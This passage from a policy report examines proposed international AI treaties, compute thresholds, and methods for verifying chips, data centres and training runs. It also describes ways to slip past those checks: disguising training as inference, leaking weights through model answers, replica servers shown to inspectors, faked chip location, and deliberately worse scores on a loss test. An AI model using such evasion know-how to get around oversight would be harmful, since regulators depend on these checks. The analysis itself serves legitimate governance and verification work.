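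The draft also permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. States should use them only as a last resort, when there is credible evidence of a serious violation, and must publish a justification. A member can complain that another has misused these powers, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

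Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects the two countries' real power over AI and that a small body can act quickly. The Council could admit more members later, and other states could attend some of its discussions. In response to the danger of authoritarian rule, they argue that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence. They also suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow and requiring transparency.

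The comparison with a private superintelligence is persuasive only if someone could soon build one and control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to control one, although they would see an uncontrolled system as an even stronger reason for the treaty. Neither possibility is a reason to let the two most powerful members judge complaints about their own use of force. The founders could give that task to a separate panel without weakening the limits on training.

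Belfield's chips agreement would create a milder hierarchy, with a few supplier countries deciding who could buy. He replies that export controls already give them this power, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to qualify. That would be an improvement if the standards were clear and the suppliers followed them, but much less of one if a supplier could still refuse a certified state for unrelated political reasons.

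The IAIO would spread power more widely, but Trager and colleagues recognise that leading states may not join without extra influence. They point to the IAEA, whose board reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Seats based on AI capability could pass to other countries as they caught up. States without frontier developers would still need enough votes to stop the leaders from writing rules that suit only themselves.

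### Outsiders, delay and lost benefits

Trade restrictions put pressure on a non-member state that needs foreign customers or chips. They are much weaker against the United States, which has most of the AI compute, a huge home market and a government opposed to binding international rules. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group of states and expanding it, but their comparison with aviation is strongest when the largest markets take part.

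The draft treaty depends even more on the leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in most other countries through access to chips, security benefits and, if necessary, sanctions.

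International standards can be slow to negotiate, and one that takes three years may be obsolete when it takes effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of states deal with urgent risks first. Trager and colleagues think a non-profit or partnership could update rules faster than a traditional treaty body. They also note that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those governments had more interests in common than the United States and China have on AI.

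This objection applies most strongly to Belfield's phased approach, because he says that building the institutions may take years or decades. He replies that progress can be incremental and that governments have already taken the first steps. Limits could change quickly under the draft treaty, but leaving AI chips in existence would let a state that broke the treaty start large training runs with little warning. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding, but chose monitoring to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

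A ban on larger training runs would mean losing medical, scientific and economic gains from better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people could keep using current systems and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a few years of safety research would be enough, could reasonably reject a halt lasting decades. Licensing would allow more of the benefits, but it depends on regulators being able to recognise a dangerous model before it causes serious harm.

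### An undeclared training run under two designs

Suppose a company from country A rents 4,000 H100s in country B, a member of the regime. It trains a model for 30 days without telling B's regulator. If it uses the chips at 40% of their speed:

4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

The run exceeds the 10^24 figure in both the IAIO proposal and the draft treaty.

**Under the IAIO**, B's regulator is responsible for the data centre. The operator should have checked the company's licence and reported the training, so B could fine the operator or withdraw its licence. If B had asked the IAIO to monitor its companies, IAIO staff might have found the training run, but B would still impose the penalty.

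The IAIO would then have to decide whether B had made one mistake or could not enforce its rules. If B could not enforce them, the IAIO could withdraw B's certification, and other members would restrict B's AI products and possibly its chip imports. This would also hurt companies in B that had obeyed the rules, while the company that trained the model might move to another country. Governments A and B could each say that the other should have licensed it, so the standards would need to state which government is responsible for a foreign developer.

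**Under the draft treaty**, B must not permit any entity in its jurisdiction, whatever its nationality, to carry out such a run. If B discovers the run, B must stop it and report it to the technical body. The company could resume only with the body's approval.

If another member suspects the run first, it can notify B, the Director-General and the Council. B must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation is inadequate, the other member can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, B must grant access within 24 hours. If B uses all its time, the process takes at least six days, plus the time the Council spends deliberating. That could still be soon enough to interrupt a 30-day run. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, require B to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

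This is much faster than waiting for an audit of B's regulator, but both members of the Council must agree to it. If country A is the United States or China, it could veto the inspection and protect its own company. Under the IAIO, A would have no veto unless the founders gave it one, but international inspectors would have no right to enter the data centre.

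## Setting the thresholds at which the rules apply

Both designs use 10^24 operations as a threshold, the level of compute or capability at which a duty begins to apply. Existing laws set theirs at other levels, and any fixed figure becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

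Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the European Union's main threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

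Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10^25 with the larger, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. A declaration form should therefore ask for both the total parameter count and the number used per token.

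The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend the use of compute as a threshold on the grounds that it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

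### What each line triggers

| Threshold | Where | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates text, speech, images or video | EU | Keep technical documentation; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| 10^26 operations | California | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents to the state |
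| 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | California | Also publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

New York has passed a similar law. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

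The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. In one example from the guidelines, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train falls outside the rules because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still fall within the rules if it is unusually versatile.

A model of weather patterns or physical systems is outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The same reasoning would exclude a model that works only with genetic sequences, even though it might help someone design a pathogen. The revoked US order addressed this risk by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An international regime would need a similar threshold.

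### Why a fixed line decays

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year. Then:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (yearly factor)^t

At the threefold yearly fall in required compute mentioned earlier, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. A developer could then produce it while staying well below the EU threshold.

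*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of the yearly factor for algorithmic progress, from Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called his a guess. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

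| Estimate | Yearly factor | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI (halving every eight months) | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

Patel and Han's figure may be lower because they trained each model with at most 10^19 FLOP. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If so, no single rate fits both a university's model and a frontier company's.

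These estimates largely predate 2026, when progress may have sped up. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after that stage. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Under the scaling law described earlier, the loss should fall by less each year if compute grows steadily.

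The finding does not supply a new yearly factor for the table, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use it better. gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once. The loss data fit that account, since they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI also had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

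Even so, a regulator should not treat a yearly factor of three or four as the maximum. If the factor were ten, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^23 two years later, and at that level EU duties are mostly about documentation.

### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Frontier developers keep using more compute, while the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, the frontier moves from 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. Over the same period, the compute needed to match the original frontier model falls to about 10^24 FLOP. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and misses new models that have the capabilities that originally worried regulators.

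The European debate has mostly been about the first problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models looked likely to exceed the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

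Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If regulators want to examine whatever is newest and least understood, they should raise it as the frontier moves. If they are worried about a specific ability, such as help with making a pathogen, they should lower it as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Because a single threshold cannot serve both purposes, a regime could use a low one for a short declaration and a higher one for extensive testing, with a separate trigger for known dangerous abilities.

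### Abilities that training compute misses

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve its performance at tasks such as mathematics and coding. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. EU and California law both count the compute used for this stage, but a model just below a threshold could still improve a great deal before the extra compute pushed it over the threshold.

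**Compute at run time.** A model can also do better if it works on a problem for longer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so with the 400-billion-parameter model:

2 × 400 billion × 1,000 tokens = 8 × 10^14 FLOP

An answer of 100,000 tokens would take 100 times as much compute, but the model's legal total would remain 3.6 × 10^25 because neither law counts the compute used to answer users.

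The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools showed no such speedup, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. A regulator who tests a model under such limits may therefore underestimate what a well-funded user can do with it.

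**Models trained on other models' outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on text from a larger one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model and generates 1 trillion tokens, and the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens in all:

Generating the text: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

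EU law counts the compute used to generate training data, so the total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold. That total does not include the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap with a bill, passed in June 2025, that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. An international regime could ask developers to name any model whose outputs they trained on.

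### Downloadable models

The best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by months. If the lag is six months, a dangerous ability that a closed developer reports in January may be freely available in July. Oversight of the closed developer would then give others six months to fix vulnerable software or improve screening of synthetic DNA orders, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

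Some capable downloadable models are also below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 with slightly less. Below the threshold, EU law exempts models with a free and open-source licence from most documentation duties, under certain conditions.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120B that would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, so training it further on a billion tokens would take:

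6 × 5 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than 1/50,000 of the limit, and it could be enough to weaken the model's safety training. Any compute threshold low enough to catch changes this small would also cover a large share of ordinary software work. The practical time to intervene is before the developer publishes the weights, which is possible only if the developer's own country belongs to the regime.

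### Alternatives to a compute line

| Trigger | Can a regulator apply it before training? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Efficient, specialised or distilled models |
| Tested capability | No | Abilities that the tests do not cover or the model conceals |
| Size of company | Yes | A dangerous model from a small or state-funded developer |
| Chips on a site | Yes | Training split among several sites |
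| Pretraining loss | Partly, by forecasting | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Designation by officials | Rarely | Models that officials do not know about or prefer to ignore |

Under a capability threshold, a rule could apply once a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. This targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but it takes effect only after training, when someone may already have stolen the weights.

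**Company size.** California's revenue test spares small companies the cost of writing a full safety framework, and revenue is easy to check against tax records. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with wealthy investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and a military laboratory may have no revenue. California therefore sensibly uses revenue only to add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

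A chip limit lets inspectors act before training starts. The 2023 US order set its limit for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each, with a condition on networking speed. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s. These limits also weaken over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

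*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total error of 30. A company that splits the sentence into 30 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 40 reports 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. Cheating is harder to prevent, because a developer could make a model predict the test text slightly worse without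 losing much useful ability.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to spend the pause developing better training methods.

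Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria are public and include the model's size, test results and number of users. This is a useful way to catch distilled and specialised models, provided officials must give reasons that the developer can challenge.

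### The classified threshold in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 combines a capability trigger with designation. It creates a category of "covered frontier models", based on a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are responsible, in consultation with the White House and the national standards institute, NIST, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the order gave them until 1 August to develop a testing process and set the threshold.

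The testing process is classified. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says developers of models with significant cyber abilities should expect to ask the government whether they are covered.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a detailed list of the most worrying abilities would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact passing score could train a model to fall just short of it. Because developers join the scheme voluntarily, a secret threshold does not expose anyone to punishment under a rule they cannot read.

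But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two similar models alike. Congress could provide some accountability by questioning the officials in closed session. Foreign governments could not, even if a covered model could be used against their hospitals or power grids. If the United States certified to an international authority that none of its new models had crossed the line, the authority could not judge what that meant.

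The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the types of ability it tests, a general description of the threshold, and the number of models designated each year. It could also tell each developer why its model was designated. Inspectors from an international authority might examine the full tests under secrecy rules, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does with sensitive industrial information. A secret threshold would be much harder to defend if it became binding, because developers and states cannot accept a standard they are not allowed to know.

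### Changing and contesting a threshold

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. In California only the legislature can change the threshold, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. The EU procedure is fast enough in principle, but the Commission has to start it, and the 10^25 FLOP figure from 2023 was still in force in July 2026. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, abilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

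An international authority should therefore have to review its thresholds on fixed dates. At the same rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls 1.7-fold between reviews if they are held every six months, and ninefold if they are held every two years. Technical staff could propose changes and publish their reasons, and the member states could decide by a qualified majority. No country should have a veto, because governments have an interest in setting thresholds just above their own companies' models.

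The most useful evidence would come from testing models just below the threshold. If several of them had a dangerous ability, the threshold would be too high. If many models above it had no worrying abilities, the authority could raise it or reduce the duties. Staff should also track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Outside evidence can help too. After a month of public consultation in 2025, the Commission changed the lower threshold it had proposed for its guidelines, because some of its reference models came from non-commercial researchers and were unrepresentative.

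Developers need notice of a threshold change, because a large training run can take three months. An ordinary change could take effect after 90 days, so that few runs become unlawful halfway through. In an emergency, the authority could lower the threshold immediately for new runs and give developers a few days to declare runs already under way. The emergency change should expire unless members confirm it, as in the draft treaty. Raising a threshold is rarely urgent, so it should always go through the ordinary procedure.

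A company should be able to contest both the calculation and the conclusion. It might show that it counted inactive parameters by mistake, or that its model has only narrow abilities. EU law already lets a developer argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. An independent panel should hear such cases within a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The safety duties should continue in the meantime, so that a company can't file a weak objection and release the model before the panel rules.

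A state might object that a new threshold covers its leading company but narrowly exempts a rival state's. It should be able to demand the evidence behind the threshold and a new vote. States should also be able to argue that a threshold is too high, since a country with no frontier developers may still be harmed by a model that nobody had to declare.

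## Declaring and checking chips, data centres and training runs

A threshold matters only if someone other than the developer can find out who has crossed it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task in two. The authority must check that declarations are accurate and the declared work follows the rules, and that no one is doing undeclared work in declared or hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strict inspection of declared sites achieves little if nobody can find the hidden ones.

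Consider a declared site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that rate. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With monthly inspections, the operator could start this run just after one visit and finish it before the next. With weekly inspections, the run could still reach about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP between visits. The authority therefore needs equipment permanently at the site that keeps records between inspections.

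### A register of chips

A chip register like Belfield's works only if every holder reports each time it receives, moves, sells or destroys a chip. Very few plants can make advanced chips, so the manufacturer's entry is the easiest to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that states could track all new AI chips today, because in the worst case they could halt production at those plants.

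Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or many small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). An auditor can trace a random sample of chips through licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, partly because sellers can forge documents. US export records show how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many it still has, so an international register would need regular inventory reports from every large owner.

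The authority could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be a small burden, since data centres already replace about 0.45% of such chips each year. But at the example site that is 450 chips, and 20 requests a month would add more than half to that work, so return requests are better suited to spot checks across many owners than to auditing one site.

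**Location checks.** A chip can help confirm where it is. A server at a known place sends it a coded question, the chip signs the answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for a later generation of chips. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

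The cost is low on any estimate, with the highest figure about the price of 400 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald give $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million for software. Ansari reports a total below $1 million over several years, citing the same earlier study.

Sources disagree more about security. Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks as highly effective, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its survey warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and fake its location. A smuggler may lack the skill to do this, but a government probably has it. Location checks are therefore more useful for enforcing export controls than for verifying a treaty between major powers. They also do not work while a chip is in transit or in storage.

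**Chips already sold.** Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. A register can keep this number from growing, but finding the missing chips requires other methods.

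### Finding undeclared sites

A large AI data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for power and cooling, and assumes the same chip speed and utilisation as the example site.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | FLOP in 29 days | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10^26 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
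| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10^24 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10^23 | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less practical for finding smaller data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw steady power day and night, so the records can only provide a list of places to investigate, and only if the electricity companies cooperate.

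These limits affect where a treaty can usefully set its thresholds. The draft treaty to stop superintelligence would ban most training above 10^24 FLOP, but a site with 1,000 chips could reach that threshold in a month, and satellites would probably not detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Their figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

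Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement and put more weight on tracking chips and talking to people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so such projects have many potential witnesses. The authority could interview staff privately and offer them a protected channel for reporting violations, and governments could share intelligence. None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a government that used a small, loyal team. There will also be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

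Developers may not need a large site. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the possibility that it can, and would apply the rules to small data centres as well as large ones. If the method does keep up, the register would matter more than the satellites, because developers would still have to get their chips from a supplier.

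### Inspecting a declared site

Inspectors start with the register's list of serial numbers for the site. They choose some at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that a sample of 299 includes none of the missing ones is:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

If 1% of the chips at a site with 100,000 were missing, inspectors who sampled 299 would have a 95% chance of noticing. At five minutes per chip, this would take one team about 25 hours. To detect a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would have to sample about 3,000 chips. The smaller sample could still miss a loss that matters under a strict treaty, because 1% of this site is 1,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

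Inspectors need to do more than read the labels on equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them, test that the equipment works and look for altered labels. A stronger but slower test is to have each sampled chip sign a message with its built-in key.

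**Seals and cameras.** After the count, inspectors can seal the server cabinets and leave cameras at the doors and loading bays, as the IAEA does in nuclear stores. At the normal failure rate, the operator of the example site would open a cabinet more than once a day to replace a chip. The rules should allow these repairs if the operator logs each opening and keeps the failed chip for the next inspection. Without this procedure, inspectors would find so many unexplained broken seals that they would learn to ignore them.

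Remote video inspections cost less than visits, but AI can now generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and asking staff to do something unexpected during the inspection, such as holding up a code. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors also visit during construction to check the building for hidden rooms.

**Power as a cross-check.** Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the example site would draw about 100 MW. The estimate by Sastry and colleagues implies more than 125 MW, before cooling and networking. A reading of 250 MW would suggest many undeclared chips, and one of 40 MW would suggest that many declared chips were missing or idle. But the meter could not replace the count, because removing 1,000 chips would change the reading by only about 1 MW.

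### Recognising training from electricity use

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, but their power use gives some indication. When many chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power. Serving users produces a less regular pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and for three of them the software still detected at least 99% of the training.

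*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from sensors inside the chips to detect training without adding overhead. Accuracy was 98% across nine types of chip, but as low as 43% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. An operator might also falsify readings from its own chips, which is harder to do with an external sensor.

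Both methods rely on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on one H200 and looked for anything different. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at the example site had its own monitor with that error rate, there would be:

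100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

The authority would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, which a large training run should produce. It would also have to control the chips while it records permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without appearing faulty. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

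A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight ways of hiding training they tested, only one worked against their method, and a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this disguise increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If the same increase applied at the example site, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

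The result is promising, but nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Even after recognising training, the authority still has to find out whether it was allowed. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to verify compliance by itself.

### Recording network traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre without showing it to the authority. It works as follows:

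1. The device sits on the cables between the computers and the outside world. For each group of data packets, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash does not reveal the data itself.
2. The authority receives only the hashes. The operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the authority picks hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which calculates the hashes again and checks the work against the declaration.

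The number of hashes to check does not depend on the amount of traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, a sample of 3,200 will include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The device is meant to prevent people from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, not to stop the work itself. It is useful only if every other route out of the building is closed, so inspectors would have to check for other cables, radio transmitters and people carrying storage drives.

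So far the design exists only as a simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect that faster hardware can close this gap, because similar devices already run at full speed. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

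The largest remaining gap is that data can be hidden in a model's answers. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making models give exactly repeatable answers would help close this gap.

Inspectors could also record traffic between the chips inside a data centre, which would reveal more about what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues note that recording all the traffic would require redesigned networking hardware.

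### Re-running samples of declared work

A developer can save snapshots of a model's weights during training, together with a record of the data used between them. The authority picks a snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training on trusted computers and checks whether the result is close to the developer's next snapshot. If it is, the developer probably trained the model as declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake some records, so the authority would need further tests.

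Repeating work from the example site would be slow. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 100 minutes to repeat one minute of training on 100,000 chips. To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1% of the run, the authority would need 299 one-minute samples:

299 × 100 minutes ≈ 21 days

The developer would also have to save a snapshot every minute, because it would not know which minutes the authority would choose. Over 29 days that is about 42,000 snapshots, or 42 petabytes if each takes one terabyte. Saving snapshots less often would reduce storage, but each sample would then take longer to repeat.

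Re-running declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out. To detect omissions, the authority can add up the declared operations and compare the total with what the site could have performed. If the chips had been busy for all 29 days but the declarations came to only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to explain the other 3 × 10^25. This method cannot find small runs. If the authority's estimate of utilisation were wrong by 5%, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP could go undetected.

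### Limits on links and features built into chips

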